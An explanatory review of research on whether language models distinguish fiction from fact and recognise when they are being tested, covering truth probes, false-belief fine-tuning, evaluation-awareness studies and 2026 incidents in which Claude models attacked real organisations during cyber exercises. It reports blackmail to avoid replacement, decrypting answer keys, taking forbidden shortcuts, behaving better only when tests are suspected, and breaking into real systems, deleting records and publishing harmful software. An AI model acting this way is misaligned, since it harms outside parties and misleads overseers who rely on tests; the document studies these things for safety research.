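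Fictional events can be plausible. Sherlock Holmes rents rooms in London, which a real detective could easily do. Directions that track plausibility might help a model recognise that a story about a dragon is fictional, but they would be little use with realistic stories.

### Truth probes and Bikini Bottom

Other researchers have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why models would encode this information. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so a model can better predict what comes next if it represents whether the preceding text is true. Their small artificial model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a direction in its activations. By the same reasoning, a model should predict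 text better if it represents that a passage belongs to the Holmes stories, though their experiment didn't involve fiction.

Truth probes may be less robust than they seem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of the original statements and argues that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added fictional and invented statements to this kind of test. They tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The fictional statements included "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The invented ones included "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

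The researchers first recorded which true statements a probe accepted. They then relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and calculated

retraction rate = (true statements no longer accepted) / (true statements accepted before).

In a second experiment, the model itself was asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither, with 100 fictional or invented statements placed before the question. The table gives the median retraction rates for this experiment.

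| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, resembling true and false statements in spelling | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, resembling fictional statements in spelling | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true in the story | 17% | 29% |

The probes were far more stable, with retraction rates below 2% for cities and 8% for word meanings. Dies and colleagues interpret both experiments as showing that unfamiliar statements tend to be more disruptive than familiar fiction.

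The comparison is less direct than it looks. Retraining a probe doesn't change the language model. A low retraction rate also doesn't show that the probe can tell fiction from fact, since a probe that accepted every statement would have a rate of zero. The questions do test the models' behaviour, but a model that has just been given 100 sentences about places like Norminsk could reasonably treat the next sentence as fictional too.

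Statements that are true in a story caused fewer retractions than the full set of fictional statements. This could mean that models represent what is true in a story. However, the probabilities the models gave to the words suggest that these statements were also more familiar to them. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate familiarity from the factors that accompany it.

### An inventor who never lived

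Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared what Phi-2, a small model, retrieves about real and invented people. Phi-2 confidently completed both "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil" and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the" with "first practical electric motor".

The last step of a language model multiplies its internal state by a matrix *W* to give every possible next word a score. Tuomi subtracted the state for one prompt, *h*₂, from the state for the other, *h*₁, at an earlier layer and applied the same matrix:

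scores = *W*(*h*₁ − *h*₂).

The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, so the highest scores show what is specific to the first prompt and the lowest show what is specific to the second. The top words for Tesla included "alternating" and "electric", while those for Vogelkirche were only pieces of his name, such as "Vog" and "von". The result was similar when the real and invented names were the same length.

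A language model's confidence alone doesn't show whether its subject is real or invented. Phi-2 predicted a height of 3,724 metres for Mount Cook in New Zealand and about 2,800 metres for the invented Mount Silverhorn. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, was almost the same for both (2.14 and 2.36). The internal readout for Mount Cook included "volcano" and "climbers", while Silverhorn's had only numbers such as "1100" and "1200".

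Tuomi picked these examples from several hundred readings as the most illustrative, so they don't show how often the method works. They also reflect familiarity more than fiction, because all the unreal people and places were newly invented. The readout for Sherlock Holmes would presumably include many facts about Watson and Baker Street.

Language models have internal signals for whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that respond to familiar names, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones, across different types of entity. A probe trained to separate real names from invented ones could therefore succeed by reading these features, without detecting whether the named thing exists.

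### Real or fictional?

A simpler test asks the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gave a model a question such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional?" and wrote the start of its answer, "It is". They then read the probabilities of the possible next words. In its simplest form, the score for an entity *e* is

*p*(*e*) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

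The score for each entity is an average over several wordings and system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). The separation is the average score for real entities minus the average for unreal ones. It is 1 if the model tells them apart perfectly and 0 if it can't tell them apart at all.

The results depend heavily on the wording. Nutter and colleagues tried 15 wordings and rejected eight because they separated the groups too poorly. "In truth, X is", followed by "real" or "not real", did not separate them. They also dropped five of 156 candidate entities that one of their models misclassified. The untrained models' high scores are therefore partly a result of selection, and the changes after further training are more informative.

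*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) applied this test to 24 known fictional entities and 24 newly invented ones, each matched with a real entity of the same type. The original Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the known fictional entities, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, an average score of 0.002 and their real counterparts, such as Eton College, an average of 0.994.

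This is the best evidence that models don't detect only familiarity, since a model going by familiarity would have called Hogwarts real. Familiarity may still have some effect. The real entities matched with invented ones, which include less famous examples such as the town of Ravenglass, averaged a little lower, at 0.946.

However, the result concerns the model's answers, and probes could still be detecting familiarity. Researchers could test this by training a probe on real and invented names and then applying it to Hogwarts, which is invented but familiar. If the probe classified Hogwarts as real, it would have been detecting familiarity. The same would be true if it classified real but obscure villages as invented.

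### How training blurs the boundary

Researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief, for example that it is not being tested. A common technique is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they generate thousands of articles, reports and other documents that assume the belief is true, then train the model on them.

Nutter and colleagues found that training a language model on documents about an AI model with some unusual behaviour, such as promoting itself, can change what the trained model treats as real in general. They call this reality drift. Documents of this kind often mention invented companies and people. After training on them, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%.

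They suspected that the documents were interfering with the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Their alternative, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting change in its weights to the chat model:

grafted model = chat model + (trained base model − base model).

The table shows the separation in percentage points, averaged over four such behaviours. The truth probe was trained on unrelated facts and then applied to statements that various things exist.

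| Model and test | Original | Chat model trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, answers: real and invented | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, answers: real and known fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, probe: real and invented | 30.0 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, answers: real and invented | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, answers: real and known fiction | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
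| Llama-3.3-70B, probe: real and invented | 28.6 | 11.1 | 20.7 |

The answers and the probe both show the boundary between real and unreal things weakening. In its answers, Qwen3-14B came to accept more unreal things. On the probe, real things mainly came to look less real, falling from 76% to 60%, while invented ones rose only from 45% to 50%. A model's answers therefore do not directly reflect what the probe measures.

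Grafting sometimes installs the intended behaviour less strongly, particularly in Llama. In a separate experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on the documents before giving it chat training. Its scores for invented entities rose by only 5 points compared with a control model. This supports their view that the drift comes largely from training a finished chat model, rather than from the false documents alone.

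Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about many facts, instead of training a new model for each false fact. They stated each fact in a marked slot in the prompt, and wanted the model to believe any fact placed there. They also included true facts and ordinary conversations, partly to keep the model unchanged when the slot was empty.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Score for invented entities | Separation from real ones | Score for known fiction | Separation from real ones |
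|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Trained to believe facts in the prompt | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

The method with facts in the prompt preserved the boundary better, but the slot may not explain all of the difference, because the single-fact models were trained without ordinary conversations. The estimates are also rough because there were only 24 pairs. The 95% interval for 0.842 runs from 0.755 to 0.916 and overlaps with the original model's.

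These models lost much less separation for known fiction than for invented names. This may be because a model has learned from text that Hogwarts is fictional, but treats the Merrowgate Library as fictional only because the name is unfamiliar. Training on documents written confidently about unfamiliar things could weaken that second tendency without erasing what the model has learned about Harry Potter. The Llama results fit this explanation, but Qwen3-14B lost almost as much separation for known fiction as for invented names.

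### How far an installed belief spreads

A real belief should affect related ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained to believe that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025. That model should also predict new astronomy textbooks in 2026.

Sutradhar and Roger tested this with questions that depended on the false fact without repeating it. Given the "fact" that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, their Qwen model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. When a question mentioned that Apple's website gives its founding as Cupertino in 1976, another of their models still answered 1995 and attributed the discrepancy to an invented rebranding campaign.

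To check whether the models were only pretending to believe the false facts, the researchers translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "wrong". In the original model, the average was 0.534 after a false fact and 0.007 after a true one. In the model trained to believe the false facts, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so this sign of disbelief had disappeared. The trained model also maintained the false fact after two challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original.

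But the training also reduced these words for false statements placed outside the slot, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Part of the effect may therefore be that the model became less likely to treat statements anywhere in the prompt as false. The absence of words for "false" is also weaker evidence of belief than a positive sign that the model represents the claim as true.

### Warnings that don't work

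Language models can recognise that a document is untrustworthy and still learn its claims about the world, which suggests that they do not reliably track whether a claim holds in the world or only in the document. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents with a notice saying that each was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised from this notice that the documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still strengthened the false beliefs, and clear signs of falsehood weakened the effect only for the most outrageous claims.

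*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models trained on documents that deny a claim learn it as if it were true. This happened in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Models also learned claims labelled as fictional as if they were true. One claim in the study was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. According to the news article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on documents denying this still predicted that Sheeran would beat an amateur runner "by a massive margin". Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, helped more, but the models still expressed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time on average.

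The way models learn may explain this. If a document opens with a warning that a claim is false and then repeats the claim 20 times, the model reduces its error on all 20 repetitions by making the claim more probable. Making the claim more probable only in documents with warnings would not reduce the error further, because no other document in the collection contradicts it. An image classifier is in a similar situation when its training photographs, paintings and sketches all have the label "horse". Mayne and colleagues similarly argue that models are biased towards representing the claims as true. Models can learn a solution that includes the denial, but it is unstable under further training.

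Slocum and colleagues found one way to keep false claims from affecting a model's usual truthful answers. They put the claims in the prompt, marked as false, and explicitly trained the model to pretend they were true. Since the prompt already contained the claims, the model may have had little need to store them as beliefs. But when Sutradhar and Roger used higher learning rates, which make larger changes at each step of training, their model came to believe the claims even when they weren't in the prompt.

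In a discussion of *Negation Neglect* on the website LessWrong, one reader asked what would happen if a widely read novel gave Sheeran an Olympic medal and nobody online ever pointed out that he hadn't won one. The paper's experiments suggest that a model might well learn the medal as a fact. Harry Potter is different because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and interviews that treat the books as fiction. That may be why the original Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter only a 1% chance of being real.

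## Whether models represent that they are being tested

A test is a staged version of a task. A researcher who tests an AI email assistant may invent a company, its staff and every email in the inbox, and have another program answer the assistant's messages. The inbox is a simulation in Frasca's sense, because it keeps some of a real inbox's behaviour. But the assistant's messages can't help or harm anyone, because they never reach a real person.

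Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. Developers test models to predict how they will behave in real use, and the prediction can fail if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found low rates of it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could not rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

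### Three measurements

Researchers mainly measure evaluation awareness in these ways:

- They show the model transcripts from tests and from real use, and ask it to sort them.
- They count unprompted remarks such as "this may be a test" in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.
- They train a linear probe to separate tests from real use by the model's activations.

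Sorting and remarks show what a model reports, and a probe shows what can be decoded from its activations, but none of them shows whether the model acts on the difference between a test and real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They think sorting is probably closer to an upper bound, because the question raises the possibility of a test.

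Needham and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on sorting tests from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test is rated more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that in this experiment the leading models of the time scored about 0.83 and people about 0.92. The cues included vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

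### A probe for test-like prompts

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for the difference inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They built their main probe from pairs of identical questions, such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, with the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. As Cohen and colleagues did for lookalikes in CLIP, they averaged the differences in activations between the copies to get a direction, then scored other prompts along it.

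This probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on an existing set of examples from tests and real use. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The researchers chose the probe's layer using the same examples, so its score is probably a little inflated.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four collections of prompts used to study deception. It classified 37% of the prompts as test-like in one collection, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. They conclude that many deception tests already look artificial to the model. However, the probe also flagged some real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, and the prompts it classified as tests often had more formatting. The probe may therefore have been detecting what tests usually look like.

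The researchers also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. They told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so this recovery may have come from disturbing the model rather than changing what it represented about the test.

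Llama may still use the probe's direction in other cases, even though the direction failed here. The model was following an instruction to underperform, which it could do without using any representation of whether it was in a test.

### Layout and purpose

Test questions often come with numbered options or a fixed template, while people usually write to chatbots more casually. A probe that tells the two apart may have learned only the layout. Devbunova tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying layout and purpose separately.

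She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user messages. She trained a second, "paired" probe on all four combinations, so layout alone could not predict the answer. The last two columns show how often each probe classified the prompts as tests.

| Purpose and layout | Source of the prompts | Usual probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | Standard benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
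| Test, casual layout | First lines from a test of dialogue reasoning | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual layout | Users' messages to a chatbot | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark layout | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the prompt's layout almost perfectly and did not vary with its purpose. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts in the probe's training set. Formality doesn't explain it either, because rewriting users' messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the output.

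A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose the activations contain one number for layout (5 for benchmark, −5 for casual) and one for purpose (1 for a test, −1 for real use). Benchmark questions are at (5, 1) and casual messages at (−5, −1), so the direction from the messages to the questions is (10, 2). A user's message in benchmark layout, at (5, −1), then scores

10 × 5 + 2 × (−1) = 48,

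and the probe takes it for a test. With all four combinations in the training set, the average is (0, 1) for tests and (0, −1) for real use. The direction becomes (0, 2), and the same message scores −2, on the correct side of zero.

Drawing style can mislead image probes in the same way, and familiar names can mislead probes for fiction. Rewriting a user's message as a benchmark question changes its style but not the fact that a user sent it, just as applying a sketch filter to a photograph of a living dog changes the style but not what the camera recorded.

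The paired probe's success is less conclusive than the table suggests. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise those sources rather than their common purpose. Both the paired probe and the usual probe also classified all 920 prompts from two collections of safety tests as real use. If the paired probe had learned to detect tests in general, it should have classified at least some of these prompts as tests.

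Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness. She notes that she studied one model with eight billion parameters, used only linear probes and relied on approximate substitutes for some of the combinations. Her result also doesn't directly apply to Nguyen and colleagues' probe, because both halves of each of their training pairs had the same layout. But they tested that probe largely on benchmark questions and real users' messages, where a probe that partly detected layout would also have scored well.

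### Probes and remarks disagree

If a probe detects whether a model recognises a test, the model should mention testing most often on the prompts the probe rates as most test-like. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, checked this in six open models with up to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each pair presenting the same task once as from a real user and once as from an evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe distinguished honesty-test prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

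The models then answered 1,000 of the honesty prompts three times each, and another language model rated how clearly each answer showed evaluation awareness, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0. The correlation between the probe's scores and these ratings was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, little better than for random directions.

Steering along the probe's direction can make a model mention testing. It raised the average rating by as much as 1.5 points in one model and about 0.2 in another. However, the direction hardly predicts when a model will mention testing without steering.

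The low ratings depend on how the rater scored the answers. When Heidari and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, the share of the chat-trained Olmo models' answers rated above zero rose from about 3–6% to 57–67%. The link with the probe remained weak, but the number of remarks a study reports clearly depends as much on its rater as on the model.

The Olmo developers publish versions of their models from several stages of training, so researchers can also see when the difference first appears. A probe could partly separate tests from real chats in the base model, and the first stage of chat training made the separation considerably clearer. Benchmark questions are a recognisable kind of text, so a model could learn to distinguish them without ever being tested.

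### Comparing tests with real work

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) compared staged tests with real work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They wanted to know whether models acting as research assistants would sabotage AI safety research. They used Petri, an open tool in which one language model plays the users and invents the results of the tested model's actions. To make the tests more convincing, they copied the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

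The researchers distinguished two sources of suspicion. The environment can look false, for instance because a simulated program returns an implausible result. Or the task can be suspicious in itself, such as a request to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. To separate these, they compared three kinds of session:

- real sessions in which the Institute's staff had used Claude Code;
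- simulated sessions based on summaries of the same ordinary tasks;
- simulated sessions with an opportunity for sabotage.

The models could hardly tell the simulated ordinary sessions from the real ones. Given one of each, most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulation 62% of the time. They recognised the sabotage tests much more easily and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. Improving the environment had therefore removed most of the suspicion that the environment caused, but the task still made the models suspicious.

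Souly and colleagues argue that some suspicion of the task may be unavoidable but need not invalidate a test. If the same request would seem equally suspicious in real use, the model's behaviour in the test can still be a good guide to its behaviour there. Checking this would require real sessions with comparable opportunities for sabotage, the only combination missing from their design. A survey of open models in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

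The models also sometimes suspected that real work was a test. When asked after a session whether it had been a test, they said yes about as often for the staff's real sessions as for the simulated ordinary ones. In 2026, AI agents made a similar mistake with more serious consequences when they treated the real internet as a simulation.

In the sabotage tests, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures include passing mentions, after which the models often did the task and reasoned as if the situation were real. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its chain of thought. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, although Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused the work.

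### Making tests harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making Petri's tests more realistic. In one, the model running the test drafts several versions of each message or tool result, and a copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and chooses the most realistic. In the other, the tested model runs inside the software of a real coding assistant, with the assistant's usual instructions and tools.

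Realism was measured by showing the tested model a test and a real transcript and asking which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it should choose the test half the time.

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri test | With criticised drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In a separate set of coding tests, the coding software raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but by at most three percentage points for the other models. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

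The gains in the table may be partly circular, because copies of the same model chose the drafts and then judged the finished tests. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the models also made fewer unprompted remarks about testing, and other models scored those remarks. The models still recognised the great majority of tests when asked. This may be partly because the tests tried to elicit misbehaviour, while the real transcripts were ordinary chats and coding sessions.

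The criticised drafts led to more worrying behaviour from three of the models and less from GPT-5.5. This doesn't show how the models would have behaved if they had recognised fewer tests, because the drafts also changed the tests by making harmful requests subtler and more gradual. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's improvement partly to the absence of the blunt provocations that had led it to take drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator.

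### Blackmail and stated belief

In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 leading models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it faced only replacement.

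Anthropic then ran the replacement scenario 500 times with a notice telling Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

| What Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

Believing that it is in a test may make the model behave better. This is the obvious explanation but not the only one, because Opus 4 reached its own conclusion in each run about whether it was being tested, and the runs may have differed in other ways. Reasoning about how contrived the affair and the deadline were might have led the model both to suspect a test and to think harder about ethics. Or, in a run already heading towards blackmail, the model might have called the scenario real because that fitted its plan. Anthropic also warns that a model's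 written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, and says it cannot be sure what the model really believed.

The notice provides somewhat better evidence about cause, since Anthropic decided when to include it. The percentages correspond to 59 cases of blackmail in the "real" runs and 21 in the "evaluation" runs. Even if all 69 undecided runs had ended in blackmail, the overall blackmail rate would be only 30%, compared with 86% or more without the notice. Raising the possibility of a test therefore seems to have reduced blackmail a great deal. However, the notice also told the model to deliberate before acting, and that instruction may have contributed on its own.

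### Setting the belief from outside

Researchers can add or remove statements about testing in a model's chain of thought to get better evidence of whether those statements affect its behaviour. The results so far conflict. Heidari and colleagues describe two such studies. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted statements about testing into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on benchmark behaviour, while Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such statements made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests.

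Part of the disagreement may come from treating every remark about a test as a sign of the same belief. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the remarks about ability. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that awareness of a test can also make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, if complying seems to have no real consequences. A model that believes it is being tested could reasonably comply or refuse, since it has an examiner to satisfy but its answer would harm no one.

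Steering provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Suppressing features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. This suggests its good behaviour depended partly on recognising that a scenario was staged. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model avoid real scams, so suppressing it could have removed useful caution as well as awareness of tests.

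A model's behaviour can also depend on recognising a test when its reasoning contains no detected remarks about testing. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models that had been deliberately trained to use type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They removed every detected remark about testing by resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in its reasoning. One model still used type hints more often in tests by 7 percentage points, and another by 65. Because the habit was trained in, the result shows that such behaviour is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

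Claude Opus 4.6 had no such training, but it still recognized a test and acted on that. Heidari and colleagues cite a report by Coleman (2026) on the model's attempts at 1,266 difficult web-search problems. In two cases, the model searched for the answer without success, then worked out which test it was in and decrypted the answer key. It tried to do so in 16 others.

### System cards of late 2026

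Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined transcripts of safety tests, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the awareness appeared to affect a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

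cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little idea of how the model's choices changed. The objection matters because a model that politely points out a test and one that conceals misconduct could both score highly, though only the second would make the safety results misleading.

Counting models' remarks about being tested may also become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, but only in the chain of thought. The same card reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes there better than its predecessor. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests show.

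*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that used a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt that described the task as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

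This is more direct evidence of an effect on behaviour than the blackmail figures, because peralice added the line and kept the task the same. But the evidence comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line also told the model that its behaviour mattered, which might discourage shortcuts in real use too. A useful control would replace the line with one saying that the code was for real customers and that someone would review the agent's behaviour.

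## Agents that treated the real internet as a simulation

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real organisations. For most of that time, two of them reasoned that the internet they had reached was a simulation.

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve secret text, called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact, they could reach the internet because of a configuration error, and Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. The models got into real organisations' systems, copied private data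 and deleted some records. One of them also published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that the models did not escape, because they already had internet access.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and published a much longer assessment on 9 September 2026. Anthropic had a complete record of what each model read, wrote and did, and could re-run the models from any point in that record. Staged tests can't provide this kind of evidence about belief, because a model in a staged test is right to think that nothing is real.

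### What each model concluded

Claude Mythos 5 planned to win by publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It noted early on that if this was the real internet, doing so would be a real attack and "NOT okay". According to Anthropic, it then convinced itself that it wasn't. It didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends some time before its release, so the true date can look like the future. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted actors. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

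An internal research model did run such tests. After its target machine shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens, or pieces of words, on whether the internet it could reach was real. It found a genuine security certificate, but a well-known public file store seemed to be missing, and some replies seemed too fast to have come from a distant server. Looking for such gaps is a sensible way to detect a simulation, but the model wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. It broke into another company's system and stopped only several hundred actions later, when it recognised the company's name.

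After failing to find the flag in the fictional company's systems, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name and wrote that the website and its users were real. It continued anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it.

The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, also treated outside systems as part of the exercise, though it never called them simulated. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but the command for giving up didn't work. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others and hasn't studied it in the same depth.

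### The same evidence, in and out of context

To test whether the models could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed new copies of Mythos 5 and the research model the outputs from the original runs, one at a time and without the rest of the record, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. It compared their answers with what the original models had written unprompted about the same evidence. The research model's figures cover only the period when it was deliberating about whether the system was real.

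| How the model classified the evidence | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, one piece at a time: real | 79% | 66% |
| During the run: real | 1% | 31% |
| During the run: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| During the run: ambiguous | not given | 24% |
| During the run: no view expressed | 27% | 7% |

Mythos 5's 1% represents three cases. Since the run had about 1,880 actions, the percentage presumably refers to a sample of them.

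Mythos 5 could therefore recognise signs of a real system but almost never did so during the run. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. Unlike the original, the copies also hadn't read that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts such a statement should need more evidence to reject it.

A simple calculation shows how much more. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated, so the odds of a real internet are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each new output is twice as likely to appear if the internet is real. Every output then doubles the odds, and after *n* outputs they are

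2ⁿ to 99.

After seven outputs, the odds are 128 to 99 that the internet is real, so the model should think it probably is. Hundreds of such outputs should outweigh almost any initial trust in the instructions.

The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. A defender of Mythos 5 could dispute this, because a complete replica of the internet would imitate everything at once, so no single output would count against it. But this defence works only if such a replica is plausible, and a mistake in the instructions is a much more likely explanation.

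The research model also repeated its error. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of its deliberation, it concluded that the environment was simulated. When questioned, it was more candid than Mythos 5. It acknowledged at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it reversed its conclusion and decided that the environment was real.

Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model about this possibility. It acknowledged it in about 88% of answers shortly after committing to its plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when the package went online, although it had seen far more evidence by then. The rate jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the session for the second time, which suggests the answers depended partly on how the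 model's earlier reasoning was presented to it.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers, compared with 13% ordinarily). The difference is modest, and Anthropic warns that the wording of such questions generally affects the answers. Still, if the answers were plain reports of what the model believed, they shouldn't depend on who would read them.

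### Editing the record

Asking a model questions shows only what it reports, so Anthropic tested what influenced its actions by editing the record and resampling what the model did next.

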